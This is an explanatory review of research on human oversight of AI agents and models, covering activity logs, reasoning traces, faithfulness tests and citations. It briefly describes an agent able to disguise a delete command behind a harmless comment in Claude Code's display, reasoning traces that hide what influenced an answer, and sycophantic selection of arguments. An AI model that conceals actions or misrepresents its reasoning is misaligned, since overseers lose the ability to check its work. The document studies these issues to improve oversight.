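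The researchers then watched eight experienced users work with VibeTrace. They typically began with the conversation, used the overview to find a relevant part of the run, and opened the details only for that part. Cursor positions suggest that six of the eight spent most of their time in the tree panel. The participants probably looked harder than usual, because the researchers had asked them to judge whether anything had gone wrong. Even so, some cared mainly about the final result and trusted the agent with the steps in between.

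The programmers who objected to "Read 3 files" were also spot-checking, but at the start of a run. The technology officer stopped reading as soon as Claude was looking in the right place. This check is efficient because a file name takes a second to read, and an agent that starts in the wrong part of a codebase can waste an hour. But it can't reveal an error the agent makes later in the right file.

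Several Magentic-UI users checked only when something in the result looked wrong. They would catch a negative saving or a $400 pizza. A slightly wrong youth price looks normal, so they would have no reason to open the log.

These habits suggest different improvements. For people who check from the beginning, the display should name the files or websites the agent opens first. People who start with the result may never reach a warning inside the log, so it should appear with the result. For example, if the agent estimated the youth price, the answer should say "estimated" next to that price.

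Users in Yan and colleagues' study gave VibeTrace an average score of 85.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. People may look at a display more often if they enjoy using it, but the questionnaire doesn't measure how many errors they find.

### Full logs tire people and summaries hide mistakes

Anthropic had a real problem with the terminal, because a run that lasts for days could contain thousands of tool calls, and people give up on a list that long. But a summary short enough to read can leave out the detail that would reveal a mistake, as the flowchart probably did for many participants.

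Designers can shorten a log by having software apply a fixed rule, such as replacing three file names with the number three. The result is accurate but may be useless. They can instead have a model describe what happened, for example by writing that the agent "checked the current prices", which is more informative but may be false.

Fixed rules can also mislead. Until April 2026, Claude Code might not show all of a multi-line command that began with a comment, which is a note the computer ignores. An agent could have written a harmless comment such as "list the project files" on the first line and a command to delete them on the second. Anthropic changed the display to show the whole command in such cases, and described the old behaviour as a way to spoof the interface.

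A better rule would keep the details that let a user recognise a mistake. The unofficial patch for Claude Code does this by adding the file names after "Read 3 files". When there are more than three files, it shows the last file's name and the number of others. This keeps the line short, but the last file isn't necessarily the important one. Software could instead start with failed commands, deletions and any files outside the folder the user mentioned. It could identify these from the log alone, without using a model to judge what matters.

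Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues instead leave the log at full length and give people a short guide to it. Clicking "youth price", for example, would lead to the moment when the agent looked for that price. This avoids choosing one level of detail for everybody, but it crowds the screen. Participants in the third study still complained about the amount of text and the number of parts they had to learn. One kept forgetting to deselect an item, which hid the highlights for all the other items.

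The researchers wrote the guide by hand, which no product could do for every task. AgentGUI includes an automated manager that does something similar. It turns the user's request into a list of criteria, looks for evidence in the log and the agent's files, and judges each criterion. In a test with small models, one such audit raised one model's share of completed work from 44% to 78%, because the agent went back and produced missing files. Zhao and colleagues scored only whether the files existed. An automatic checklist may therefore be reliable about whether a file exists but much less reliable about whether its contents are right. The checklist should show which of the two each tick refers to.

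### What the agent assumed, couldn't find or never did

Even a complete and readable log records only what happened. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent never scrolled down to the list of appetizers, although the heading was visible on the page. To notice this omission, a user would have to know what the page contained or compare the log with their idea of a thorough search.

A list of assumptions shows users some of these gaps. In one task, the agent had to choose a dog breed and picked the most common one. A participant said that finding such a choice in the ordinary log would have taken a lot of reading, while the list made it plain. Assumptions are also easy for users to judge, since people know where they live and whether they are bringing guests. Someone who lives in Washington can see that "not a Washington resident" is wrong without inspecting any evidence.

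Users can't easily predict these assumptions from experience. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the user lived in Washington at the Seattle Children's Museum, where all the prices are on one page. It consistently assumed that they didn't at the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box to see their price. The agent seems to have taken whichever path was easier. A user who had learned what it assumed at one site would have guessed wrong at the other.

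Showing failed searches also helps. If a checklist uses only ticks and empty boxes, users can't tell whether an empty box means the agent found evidence against a requirement or found nothing at all. In the final version of the checklist, the agent should put a red cross beside "allows dogs" if a hotel's website says it doesn't take dogs, and a yellow question mark if the website doesn't mention them, in which case the user could phone the hotel. In the second study, one participant ranked the checklist first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, whereas the other displays conveyed confidence that the participant thought was unjustified.

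A checklist of the agent's assumptions can also be incomplete. Two participants became suspicious when the checklist contained few or no assumptions. Their suspicion was justified, because an empty list can mean that the agent made none or that nobody noticed them. Participants also worried about better sources that the agent had never opened. One said they could check whether certain facts were right, but not whether the search was complete. The software could use the log to list the websites the agent visited, the searches that returned nothing and the pages it left without scrolling to the end, but not good sources that the agent never came across.

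A list of the agent's assumptions at the end of a task lets the user ignore most of them and correct the few that matter. Participants liked the questions that Magentic-UI asked, but a single task can involve dozens of small choices, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking about every assumption before acting on it would be too much of a burden.

For that to work, corrections have to be easy to make. Several participants wanted to change an assumption and have the agent redo only the part that depended on it. VibeTrace already lets users return to an earlier step and start a new branch from there. After an agent built a web application in the wrong visual style, one user went back to just before it started building, kept the earlier discussion of features, and told the agent to ask about the design first. In the aquarium task, a user could similarly change "not a Washington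 resident" to "resident" and get a new total without starting again.

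## Does showing the model's reasoning help people catch its mistakes?

In most experiments so far, people who saw a model's reasoning trusted the AI more without becoming clearly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A reasoning trace may let a reader find the step where the model went wrong, but unlike a list of the model's assumptions, it can run to pages. The best evidence that showing reasoning can help comes from school mathematics, where interactive displays helped students find errors that researchers had planted.

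### More trust without better scores

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people an AI chatbot to help with ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and chose problems so that the AI got exactly five of the ten right. One group saw only the chatbot's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of the reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to get the answer.

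| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, of 10 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Participants' estimate of their own score | 7.9 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Extra confidence when right (points out of 100) | 6.5 | 6.2 | 4.7 |

The summary raised trust but didn't change scores. People with the full trace trusted the AI just as much and solved fewer problems. Every group overestimated its score, and the full-trace group was furthest off, by 2.4 problems compared with 1.7 for people who saw only the answer. The gap between people's confidence in their right answers and in their wrong ones (last row) was small in every group, and neither the summary nor the full trace widened it.

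The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is more reliable because both groups used GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't release that model's full reasoning, so the full-trace group used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model whose reasoning anyone can read. The timing also differed. Fernandes and colleagues wanted people to read the full trace and form a tentative answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the summary and the answer arrived in one message. The full-trace group's lower scores could come from the length of the trace, the delay or the model. The smaller model may also have answered participants' follow-up questions less well.

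The researchers argue that the delay should have encouraged independent thought, so the full trace did badly despite having an advantage. That is plausible, but a trace often reveals its conclusion before it ends, so the button may not have hidden much.

Judging by participants' comments, 35% of the full-trace group mainly took the chatbot's answers, and 21% worked out their own answer and compared it with the chatbot's. In the summary group, these shares were 28% and 29%. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and some asked the chatbot to shorten it.

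People who found the chatbot more interesting and exciting overestimated their scores more. After accounting for this, the researchers found that trust added little to predicting overestimation. The researchers suggest that people took a pleasant, fluent exchange as a sign that they were doing well. But participants rated the chatbot after finishing the problems, so some may have enjoyed it more because they believed they had done well.

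These scores also can't show whether people missed the AI's errors or talked themselves out of its correct answers.

### Explanations for and against an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to directly judge an AI's answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They expected that most participants could follow an explanation but not solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people. Some groups saw R1's reasoning or a summary of it, while others saw an argument that another model wrote afterwards, either defending the answer or giving the case for and against it. The d' values below are calculated from the published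 acceptance rates.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.2 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.4 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.4 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.6 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.5 |

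Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided argument helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't quite support this, because the full trace did equally well on accuracy. Both displays led people to accept more correct answers, but people accepted fewer wrong answers only with the two-sided argument. With the full trace, they accepted as many wrong answers as before. In signal detection terms, both displays raised sensitivity by a similar amount, but the full trace also moved the criterion from about 0.2 to 0.4, so people needed stronger signs of error before they rejected an answer. The two-sided argument didn't change the criterion, which makes it the better choice when missing an error would do serious harm.

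These results are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is about one standard error. The main text includes no significance tests.

The researchers also asked whether each explanation had helped people understand how the AI reached its answer. When people called the full trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, although half were wrong, and judged 56% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. They seem to have called a trace helpful when it convinced them. People rated the one-sided argument most favourably, at 83%, even though it came from a model that had no part in producing the answer.

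The effect may also depend on whether people think they could solve the problem themselves. On problems that people thought they could solve with more time, accuracy was 47% with the answer alone, 52% with the summary and 64% with the two-sided argument. On problems they said they couldn't solve, accuracy was 47% with the answer alone and between 57% and 59% with the summary, the full trace or the two-sided argument. These subgroups are small, so the differences are only suggestive.

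### Setting aside what they know

A reasoning trace can only cover information the model had. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested what happens when the user has important information that the AI lacks. In the study, 752 people acted as hiring managers and predicted whether a company would hire each candidate. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI saw the same ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told them the AI didn't have this rating.

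Participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. They received a small payment for each correct decision. Some saw only the words "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. Others watched a short or a long version of the reasoning appear.

| | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
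| Agreement with the AI, extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the extra rating (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Everyone followed the AI less once they knew more than it did, but people who saw its reasoning kept following it more than others did. Their accuracy also improved less, partly because it was already a little higher when they and the AI had the same information. Following the AI was usually sensible at that stage, and seeing its reasoning had helped slightly. The agreement rates are therefore clearer evidence than the accuracy gains that the reasoning made people defer to the AI when they had good reason not to.

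The effect is small, but it occurred even though people knew exactly what the AI was missing and had already committed to their own answer, both of which should have protected them. A shorter trace didn't help either. The reasoning could be sound about education and experience and still lead to the wrong decision, so checking its steps would not have revealed the mistake.

### Missing steps and confident wording

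When people examine an AI's reasoning, they notice some kinds of flaw much more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one case, made up of a picture, a short description, an AI's moral judgment and its reasoning. In some cases, the researchers had removed a necessary step from the reasoning, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

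Readers flagged 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound reasoning. Their d', a measure of how well they told errors from sound reasoning that accounts for these false alarms, was about 1.5 for contradictions and 0.7 for omissions. Unlike a contradiction, an omission isn't visible in the text, so a reader can notice it only by working out what the argument needs. Some readers may also have filled in the missing step themselves because it seemed too obvious to mention.

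Omissions were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six AI models that can interpret pictures. The same models had trouble finding omissions in the altered reasoning. Asking the checker specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90%, but it then flagged half of the sound reasoning too.

People trusted the AI less after seeing flawed reasoning only if they noticed the error. Those who noticed one rated their trust at 2.0 out of 7, while those who missed it gave a rating of 3.1, about the same as people who saw sound reasoning (3.2).

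Confident wording made people less likely to flag errors in the AI's reasoning. They flagged errors in 50% of cases when the wording was cautious, 47% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it included phrases such as "without doubt". These averages seem to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. The wording didn't significantly change how much people agreed with the AI or trusted it.

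In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that even one sentence about certainty could change how often people accepted a model's answers. They showed 68 participants answers to simple factual questions with a few lines of reasoning. Participants accepted 91% of the answers when there was no statement of certainty, 96% when the model expressed confidence in its reasoning and 84% when it expressed doubt.

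The researchers also varied when the reasoning appeared. One group saw it with the answer, another after a short delay, and a third only after clicking a button. These groups accepted 89%, 95% and 88% of the answers, and the differences weren't statistically significant. With 22 or 23 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

This experiment provides little evidence about whether people catch wrong answers. In Sun and colleagues' example, the AI correctly answers that Miami isn't on the West Coast, but the faulty version of its reasoning first places the city in California. Anyone who rejected the answer because of that error would have been wrong. Across the experiment, faulty reasoning lowered acceptance from 94% to 86%. An error in the reasoning is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove the answer is wrong.

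### Displays that let people work through the steps

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that a better display of reasoning can help. In the study, 125 university students checked an AI's solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student used one of four displays to review ten solutions, deciding whether each was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

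In one problem, a bathroom floor is ten 6-inch tiles wide and 20 long, and the task is to find its area in square feet. The ordinary display shows the solution as paragraphs of text. The interactive text version splits the solution into steps that students reveal one at a time with buttons. The code version turns each step into a line that calculates a quantity, such as the width, and lets students step through the lines like a programmer looking for a bug. The graph version puts each quantity in a box and draws arrows for the calculations that connect them.

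All three interactive versions also keep the problem on the left of the screen with a short list of its important numbers. Each quantity has its own colour wherever it appears. If a step treated 6-inch tiles as 6 feet wide, a student could compare that width with the original number without searching the question.

| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
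| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the first column as error detection, but the display could have produced those gains merely by making students more suspicious. Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, better than any of the four groups. The improvement of 13 to 19 points in the second column is more convincing, because students can't identify which step is wrong just by being more suspicious.

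The paper reports the same overall test result for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is almost certainly a mistake for at least two of them. The separate comparisons with ordinary text do differ. In those, users were more accurate on both measures with every interactive display, but the differences in time weren't significant.

It is hard to say which feature helped. The three interactive displays arrange the reasoning very differently, but they didn't differ significantly in how well students judged the solutions. Revealing one step at a time probably isn't essential, because the code version didn't do this and worked about as well as the interactive text. The list of numbers and the matching colours are more likely to have helped, because all three displays had them and they make it quicker to compare a step with the question. That would fit the maze experiments, where people relied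 less on a wrong AI once checking became much easier. To find out, researchers would have to add the list and the colours to ordinary text without changing anything else.

Structuring the reasoning doesn't seem to be enough on its own to help people catch mistakes. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people look for planted errors in reasoning written in six formats, none of them interactive. The simplest was a plain series of steps. Others began with a plan, split the problem into smaller ones, or filled in a general template.

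| Format | Faulty step identified | False alarms | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Template | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

People most often preferred the format with a plan, but they were much better at finding errors in the plain steps. They voted the smaller problems the easiest format for locating errors, although it produced the most false alarms. The numbers are small, and the false-alarm rates appear to rest on about two false alarms with plain steps and five with smaller problems. On factual questions, Lim and colleagues planted errors only in the template and the smaller problems, so the formats contained different mixes of errors. Each person also saw the same problem in every format, so they could have spotted an error by comparing a faulty version with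 a sound one. The exact ranking is therefore doubtful, but these results don't suggest that dividing reasoning into labelled parts makes errors easier to find.

The solutions in both experiments were only a few steps long. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (*When the Chain Breaks*, 2026) asked nine experienced users about the much longer reasoning traces that current models produce. The users found these traces repetitive and lost track of the argument when the model changed direction. Some looked first at the plan and others at the main assumptions, and one treated repetition as a sign that the model was struggling.

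The researchers then built ReasonDiag, which splits a trace into sentences, works out how they depend on each other, and marks the suspicious ones. It searches the web to check facts. To check logic, it has a model translate the sentences into formulas and uses a separate program to test whether the conclusion follows. In one example, a trace wrongly gives 1992 as the year the Hubble Space Telescope was launched and subtracts that from 2025. The subtraction is valid, but the display can show how the wrong date carries through to the answer. ReasonDiag also marks a claim when its sources conflict or it finds none, so users have to sort out some false alarms. The 16 people the researchers interviewed found it useful, but interviews can't show how many more errors it would help people catch.

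### Why the experiments disagree

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments asked different questions.

| Experiment | Material | Comparison | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | Law-school logic problems | Reasoning or none | Participants' own answers |
| Palod and colleagues | Difficult science problems | Reasoning or none | Judging the AI's answer |
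| Chen, Gao and Liang | Hiring predictions | Reasoning or none | Participants' own decisions |
| Park and colleagues | Moral judgments about pictures | Sound or flawed reasoning | Noticing the flaw |
| Sun and colleagues | Simple facts | Time of display, wording, quality of reasoning | Accepting the answer, trust |
| Zhou and colleagues | School mathematics | Ordinary or interactive reasoning | Finding the faulty step |
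| Lim and colleagues | Mathematics, facts and logic | Six written formats | Finding the faulty step |

All the students in Zhou and colleagues' experiment saw the reasoning and had to review it, so the experiment didn't test whether seeing the reasoning is better than seeing only the answer. It is good evidence that an interactive display helps people who are already examining the steps. But it doesn't show whether someone who asked a question and got an answer would examine the steps at all, or would just feel reassured that the steps were there.

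Whether people catch a mistake also depends on the kind of error. Planted errors usually sit in one step of an otherwise sound solution, where a careful reader can locate them. Fernandes et al. and Palod et al. instead used answers that the models themselves had got wrong, and the reasoning behind such answers can be plausible throughout. For example, a model that misreads a logic problem at the start may reason consistently from there. Experiments with planted errors therefore probably overstate how often people would find mistakes in ordinary use. Participants in those experiments also knew they were looking for errors, and the mathematics students would soon have noticed that nearly every solution had one.

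Whether showing the reasoning helps may depend most on the task. A school mathematics problem contains every fact the reader needs, and any student could redo each step. The science problems were too hard for most participants to check, and in the hiring task the AI's reasoning left out the crucial fact. An interactive trace should therefore help readers catch mistakes in tasks such as converting units or applying a discount, where they can compare each step with something known to be true. It should help much less with the agent's estimate of the aquarium's youth price, because the reader would still need the price page to check it.

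### An argument to check or a record of what happened

People also read traces to find out why a model gave its answer. For that, the trace has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer. Researchers often test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint toward one option, such as a remark about what someone believes the answer is. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint.

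faithfulness = traces that acknowledge the hint ÷ cases where the hint changed the answer

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports their results as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1, both now old models. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a long trace isn't a sign of faithfulness.

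Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged 54% of the hints that invited them to agree with someone's opinion, but 36% of those that appealed to consistency. The best of these models are much more faithful than you'd expect from the 2025 figures, but Young didn't test the closed models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

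The percentages also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgment. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The test also covers only influences that researchers planted, so reasoning that mentions the use of a hint may still leave out something else that affected the answer.

In Young's study, a keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A user who sees only the answer would therefore usually miss the acknowledgment. A model summarising the reasoning might also leave it out as unimportant.

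Faithfulness matters less to a reader who treats the trace as an argument. Anyone can look up Hubble's launch year, 1990, and correct the calculation from 33 years to 35, whether or not the model actually reached its answer that way. A mathematical proof is the clearest case, because its validity doesn't depend on how its author came up with it.

A reader can check every claim in a reasoning trace and still miss bias in which claims the model included. Suppose someone asks an AI to compare two job offers and mentions that they are leaning towards the first. The trace might list five true advantages of the first job without revealing that the model picked them to agree with the user. A faithful trace would reveal that influence, but the user can't tell whether a trace is faithful. They would learn more by copying the researchers' method and asking the question again in a new chat without mentioning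 a preference. If the recommendation changes, the preference probably affected it.

An agent's trace can contain both arguments and claims about what the agent did. A user can check an argument that a two-year-old gets into the aquarium free against the price page, but needs the action log to check a claim that the agent visited the official website.

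## Do citations lead people to check, or only to trust?

Users have to open the page an AI cites to check its answer against the source, and few do. Citations still make people trust an answer slightly more, apparently even when some of the links are broken or irrelevant. Changing the layout can get people to look at sources more often, but there is much less evidence that this helps them catch wrong answers.

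### How often people open a source

Since 2024, Google has put AI Overviews, short AI-written summaries with links to sources, at the top of many search pages. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults, recorded by an app with their consent in March 2025. When a search page had a summary, they clicked on a source in the summary on 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result on 8%. When a page had no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

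The 1% is approximate. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) counted a click only if the next page a person visited was one of the first three sources in the summary, so a click on a fourth source didn't count. They also had to repeat the searches in April to find out what Google had shown, and by then some summaries may have cited different pages. The count could also be too high, because if a page appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, they counted any click on it towards the summary. These limitations are unlikely to hide a common habit of clicking on sources.

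Many of these searches probably needed no check. Someone who asks what year a film came out loses little if the answer is wrong. People also leave most search pages without clicking any result, so the 1% looks less extreme compared with the 15% for pages without a summary.

A newer experiment shows that the summaries themselves reduce visits to websites. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had 1,065 people install a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks in January and February 2026. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed the overviews and moved the other results up. Over 95% of these users noticed no change or weren't sure. On searches where Google produced an overview, people made an average of 0.38 clicks to outside websites if they saw it and 0.61 if the extension removed it. They made no outside clicks on 72% of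 these searches with the overview and 54% without it.

Nearly all of the difference in clicks came from searches where the overview was at the top of the page. Overviews lower down had no effect on clicks. Google may put overviews lower for different kinds of question, so position may not fully explain the result.

Agarwal and Sen don't report clicks on the overview's own links separately, and many of the lost visits weren't checks in the usual sense, because people would have opened the website to get the answer and read the source in the process. Once a summary has given them the answer, reading the source becomes an extra task with no reward unless something is wrong.

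People predict that they would click much more often. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos study for the AOP, a British publishers' association, in which 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chat version of search.

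Those intentions don't fit well with recorded behaviour. AI Mode came first in what the Ipsos respondents said they would do, but last in the clicks that Agarwal and Sen recorded. They sent a third group of users to AI Mode for every search, and that group averaged 0.36 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.52 for people who used Google as normal. The researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search. The comparison with the Ipsos answers is loose, because many people dropped out of the AI Mode group and its members were American, while the Ipsos respondents were British.

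In the Ipsos study, about a third of people felt no need to click on a cited source if they completely distrusted it, and about a third felt the same if they completely trusted it. Reeves argues that a respected publisher's name is enough to satisfy readers. Publishers have an interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, the most reputable sources are among those readers are least likely to open.

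Ouyang and Narechania gave 12 undergraduates questions to put to the nine chat systems and asked them to judge whether the answers were accurate. They didn't mention the references, and the students rarely used them. Hover and click rates for references were below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references. Twelve students are too few to rank the systems, but the low rates are stronger evidence than Pew's that people rarely check references, because these participants had a reason to check.

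### What a missing click can't show

Someone who doesn't click may still have checked the answer. They may know the subject, or they may search again in different words. Pew would record that second search as "continuing to search Google", and a visit to a trusted site outside the search results as leaving Google, even if the person went there to confirm the summary.

A glance at the link can be a partial check too. If an answer about ticket prices cites the aquarium's own website, the reader learns that the AI at least named a suitable source, though it may still have misread the price. People can also read an open preview without moving the mouse, so Ouyang and Narechania suggest tracking their eyes in future studies.

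People may also click a link for reasons unrelated to checking, such as to buy tickets on the aquarium's page. Click rates are therefore good evidence of a website's traffic but only rough evidence of how carefully people read.

### More trust, whatever the link

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions on any subject and rate their trust in every answer. The answers came from GPT-4 and had zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number in brackets, and hovering over it showed a web address.

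For some participants, the addresses were the top Google results for the text of the answer. Ding and colleagues call these valid, although the chatbot hadn't used them and nobody confirmed that they supported the answer. The other participants got random addresses left over from earlier participants' questions.

| Citations per answer | Average trust (1 to 10) | People who hovered over at least one |
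|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | |
| One | 8.10 | 24 of 96 |
| Five | 8.17 | 59 of 101 |

One citation raised trust by about 0.4 points, and four more added almost nothing. People with five citations were more likely to hover over one, but five citation numbers also take up more space, so some of those hovers may have been accidental. Overall, people hovered over a citation in 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%. The study used hovering as its measure of checking, which doesn't show whether anyone read the cited page.

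Ding and colleagues' estimates only weakly support their conclusion that even random citations raise trust. A valid citation raised trust by 0.39 points, and a random one by 0.27 points less. This leaves random citations about 0.13 points above no citations, which is probably only a little more than one standard error.

The gap between valid and random citations is also hard to explain. The bracketed numbers looked the same until someone hovered over them, which happened with about one answer in ten. If only those answers lost trust, each would have had to lose nearly three points to lower the average by 0.27, but checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55. It is more likely that the two groups of people differed by chance. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes such differences look more certain than they are. If the gap is due to chance,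 the fairest comparison is between any citation and none, and the rise of about 0.4 points applies to links that were often useless.

Answers that people checked also got lower trust ratings. Ding and colleagues take this as support for the idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. The study can't show whether people checked an answer because they already doubted it or trusted it less after seeing the address. Ding and colleagues also expected that people who found a random address would trust the chatbot less from then on, but they found no significant drop in the ratings of the next few answers. Either people didn't notice that the address was irrelevant, or they didn't hold it against the chatbot.

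In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested citations on a much larger scale. In spring 2024, they showed 4,927 American adults real Google AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, immigration and vaccines. One group saw the answers with clickable references, and another saw the same text without them. Participants rated each answer on a seven-point scale for qualities such as accuracy and completeness.

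References raised trust by 0.09 points. The experiment was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the effect is tiny. For comparison, people trusted an AI answer about 0.04 points less than the same text presented as an ordinary search result. References increased trust more among people without a college degree.

For each of seven questions, Li and Aral also prepared a second version of the answer, replacing one link with one that was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Every participant in the references group saw three of these altered answers, chosen at random. Trust was only 0.02 points lower for the altered answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

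The experiment shows only that one broken link among several went largely unnoticed or didn't matter to people. Participants could discover the broken link only by clicking it, and the answer's other links still worked. They also received a fixed payment, so they earned nothing extra by checking. The experiment doesn't show how they would react if the interface marked the link as broken.

References got people to look more closely at first. On the first three questions, people with references spent longer than any other group, but the difference shrank afterwards. They also clicked more, though the researchers counted every click on the page, including those on the rating questions. Ding and colleagues found that hovering did not decline in this way over the course of ten questions, perhaps because their participants were asking about things that interested them.

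### Four layouts for the same sources

In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) tested whether a better layout would change this behaviour. They had 372 people write a short argumentative essay with help from a chatbot that searched the web. Each person wrote on one of three questions, such as whether the United States should provide universal health care. Participants had to send the chatbot at least four messages and cite at least four different sources.

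All the chatbot's replies contained inline citations. The researchers also showed a card for each source with its title, website and a short extract, and they varied where the card appeared:

- In the collapsible list, the cards stayed hidden until the user clicked a button above the reply.
- The hover card appeared when the user pointed at an inline citation.
- The footer displayed all the cards below the reply.
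- The aligned sidebar kept each card next to the sentence that cited it and moved the cards as the user scrolled.

| Average per person | Collapsible list | Hover card | Footer | Aligned sidebar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers over a source card | 5 | 6 | 26 | 33 |
| Hovers over an inline citation | 18 | 17 | 10 | 8 |
| Times a person opened a source | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Seconds spent reading sources | 69 | 23 | 41 | 52 |
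| Citations in the essay | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

In the first row, the sidebar looks six times as effective as the collapsible list, partly because its cards were always visible and a moving cursor would often cross them. Users of the list had to point at the inline citations instead. Counting hovers over both cards and inline citations, the sidebar led by about 41 to 24.

Users of the collapsible list, which showed the least, opened sources most often, perhaps because they had no preview and had to open a page to learn what was in it. Users of the hover card opened the fewest sources and spent a third as long reading them. Many of them seem to have read the preview instead of opening the source. Whether this helps or hurts depends on whether the card's extract contains what the reader needs or only a plausible title.

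With every layout, people opened fewer than one source per reply on average. Everyone had to cite at least four sources, but users of the hover card opened a source only 1.2 times on average, so they must have cited mostly sources they had never opened. People also differed widely in how many sources they opened. In every group, the standard deviation was larger than the average, so a minority probably did most of the reading.

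The layouts also affected when people looked at sources. After a spell of writing, users in the sidebar group looked at a source next 52% of the time, compared with 39% in the hover-card group and 32% in the collapsible-list group. Hover-card users often inserted a citation and went straight back to writing. He and Liu see a trade-off between letting people work without interruption and getting them to consult the evidence while they write.

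Layout didn't significantly change how much people trusted the chatbot, how transparent they found it or how confident they were in their essays. He and Liu conclude that designers can make sources more prominent without putting users off. That is reasonable for large effects, but with just over 90 people in each group, the study would probably have missed an effect as small as the one Li and Aral found. It also didn't report a group without sources, so it can't show whether the cards raised trust in every layout.

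### When there are many citations

The sidebar's main benefit was better essays when the chatbot had cited many sources. A language model scored each essay on six skills, such as combining several sources and weighing the strength of evidence. As the number of citations increased, scores rose with the sidebar but stayed flat or fell with the other layouts. He and Liu suggest that the sidebar served as an extra memory, showing people which source went with which sentence so they didn't have to keep track themselves.

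At low numbers of citations, the sidebar did worse than the collapsible list, perhaps because it divided people's attention between two columns. A rough calculation shows where the two layouts were level. In the statistical model, the sidebar's score for combining sources started 1.53 below that of the list and gained 0.07 for every citation the chatbot showed:

1.53 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 22 citations

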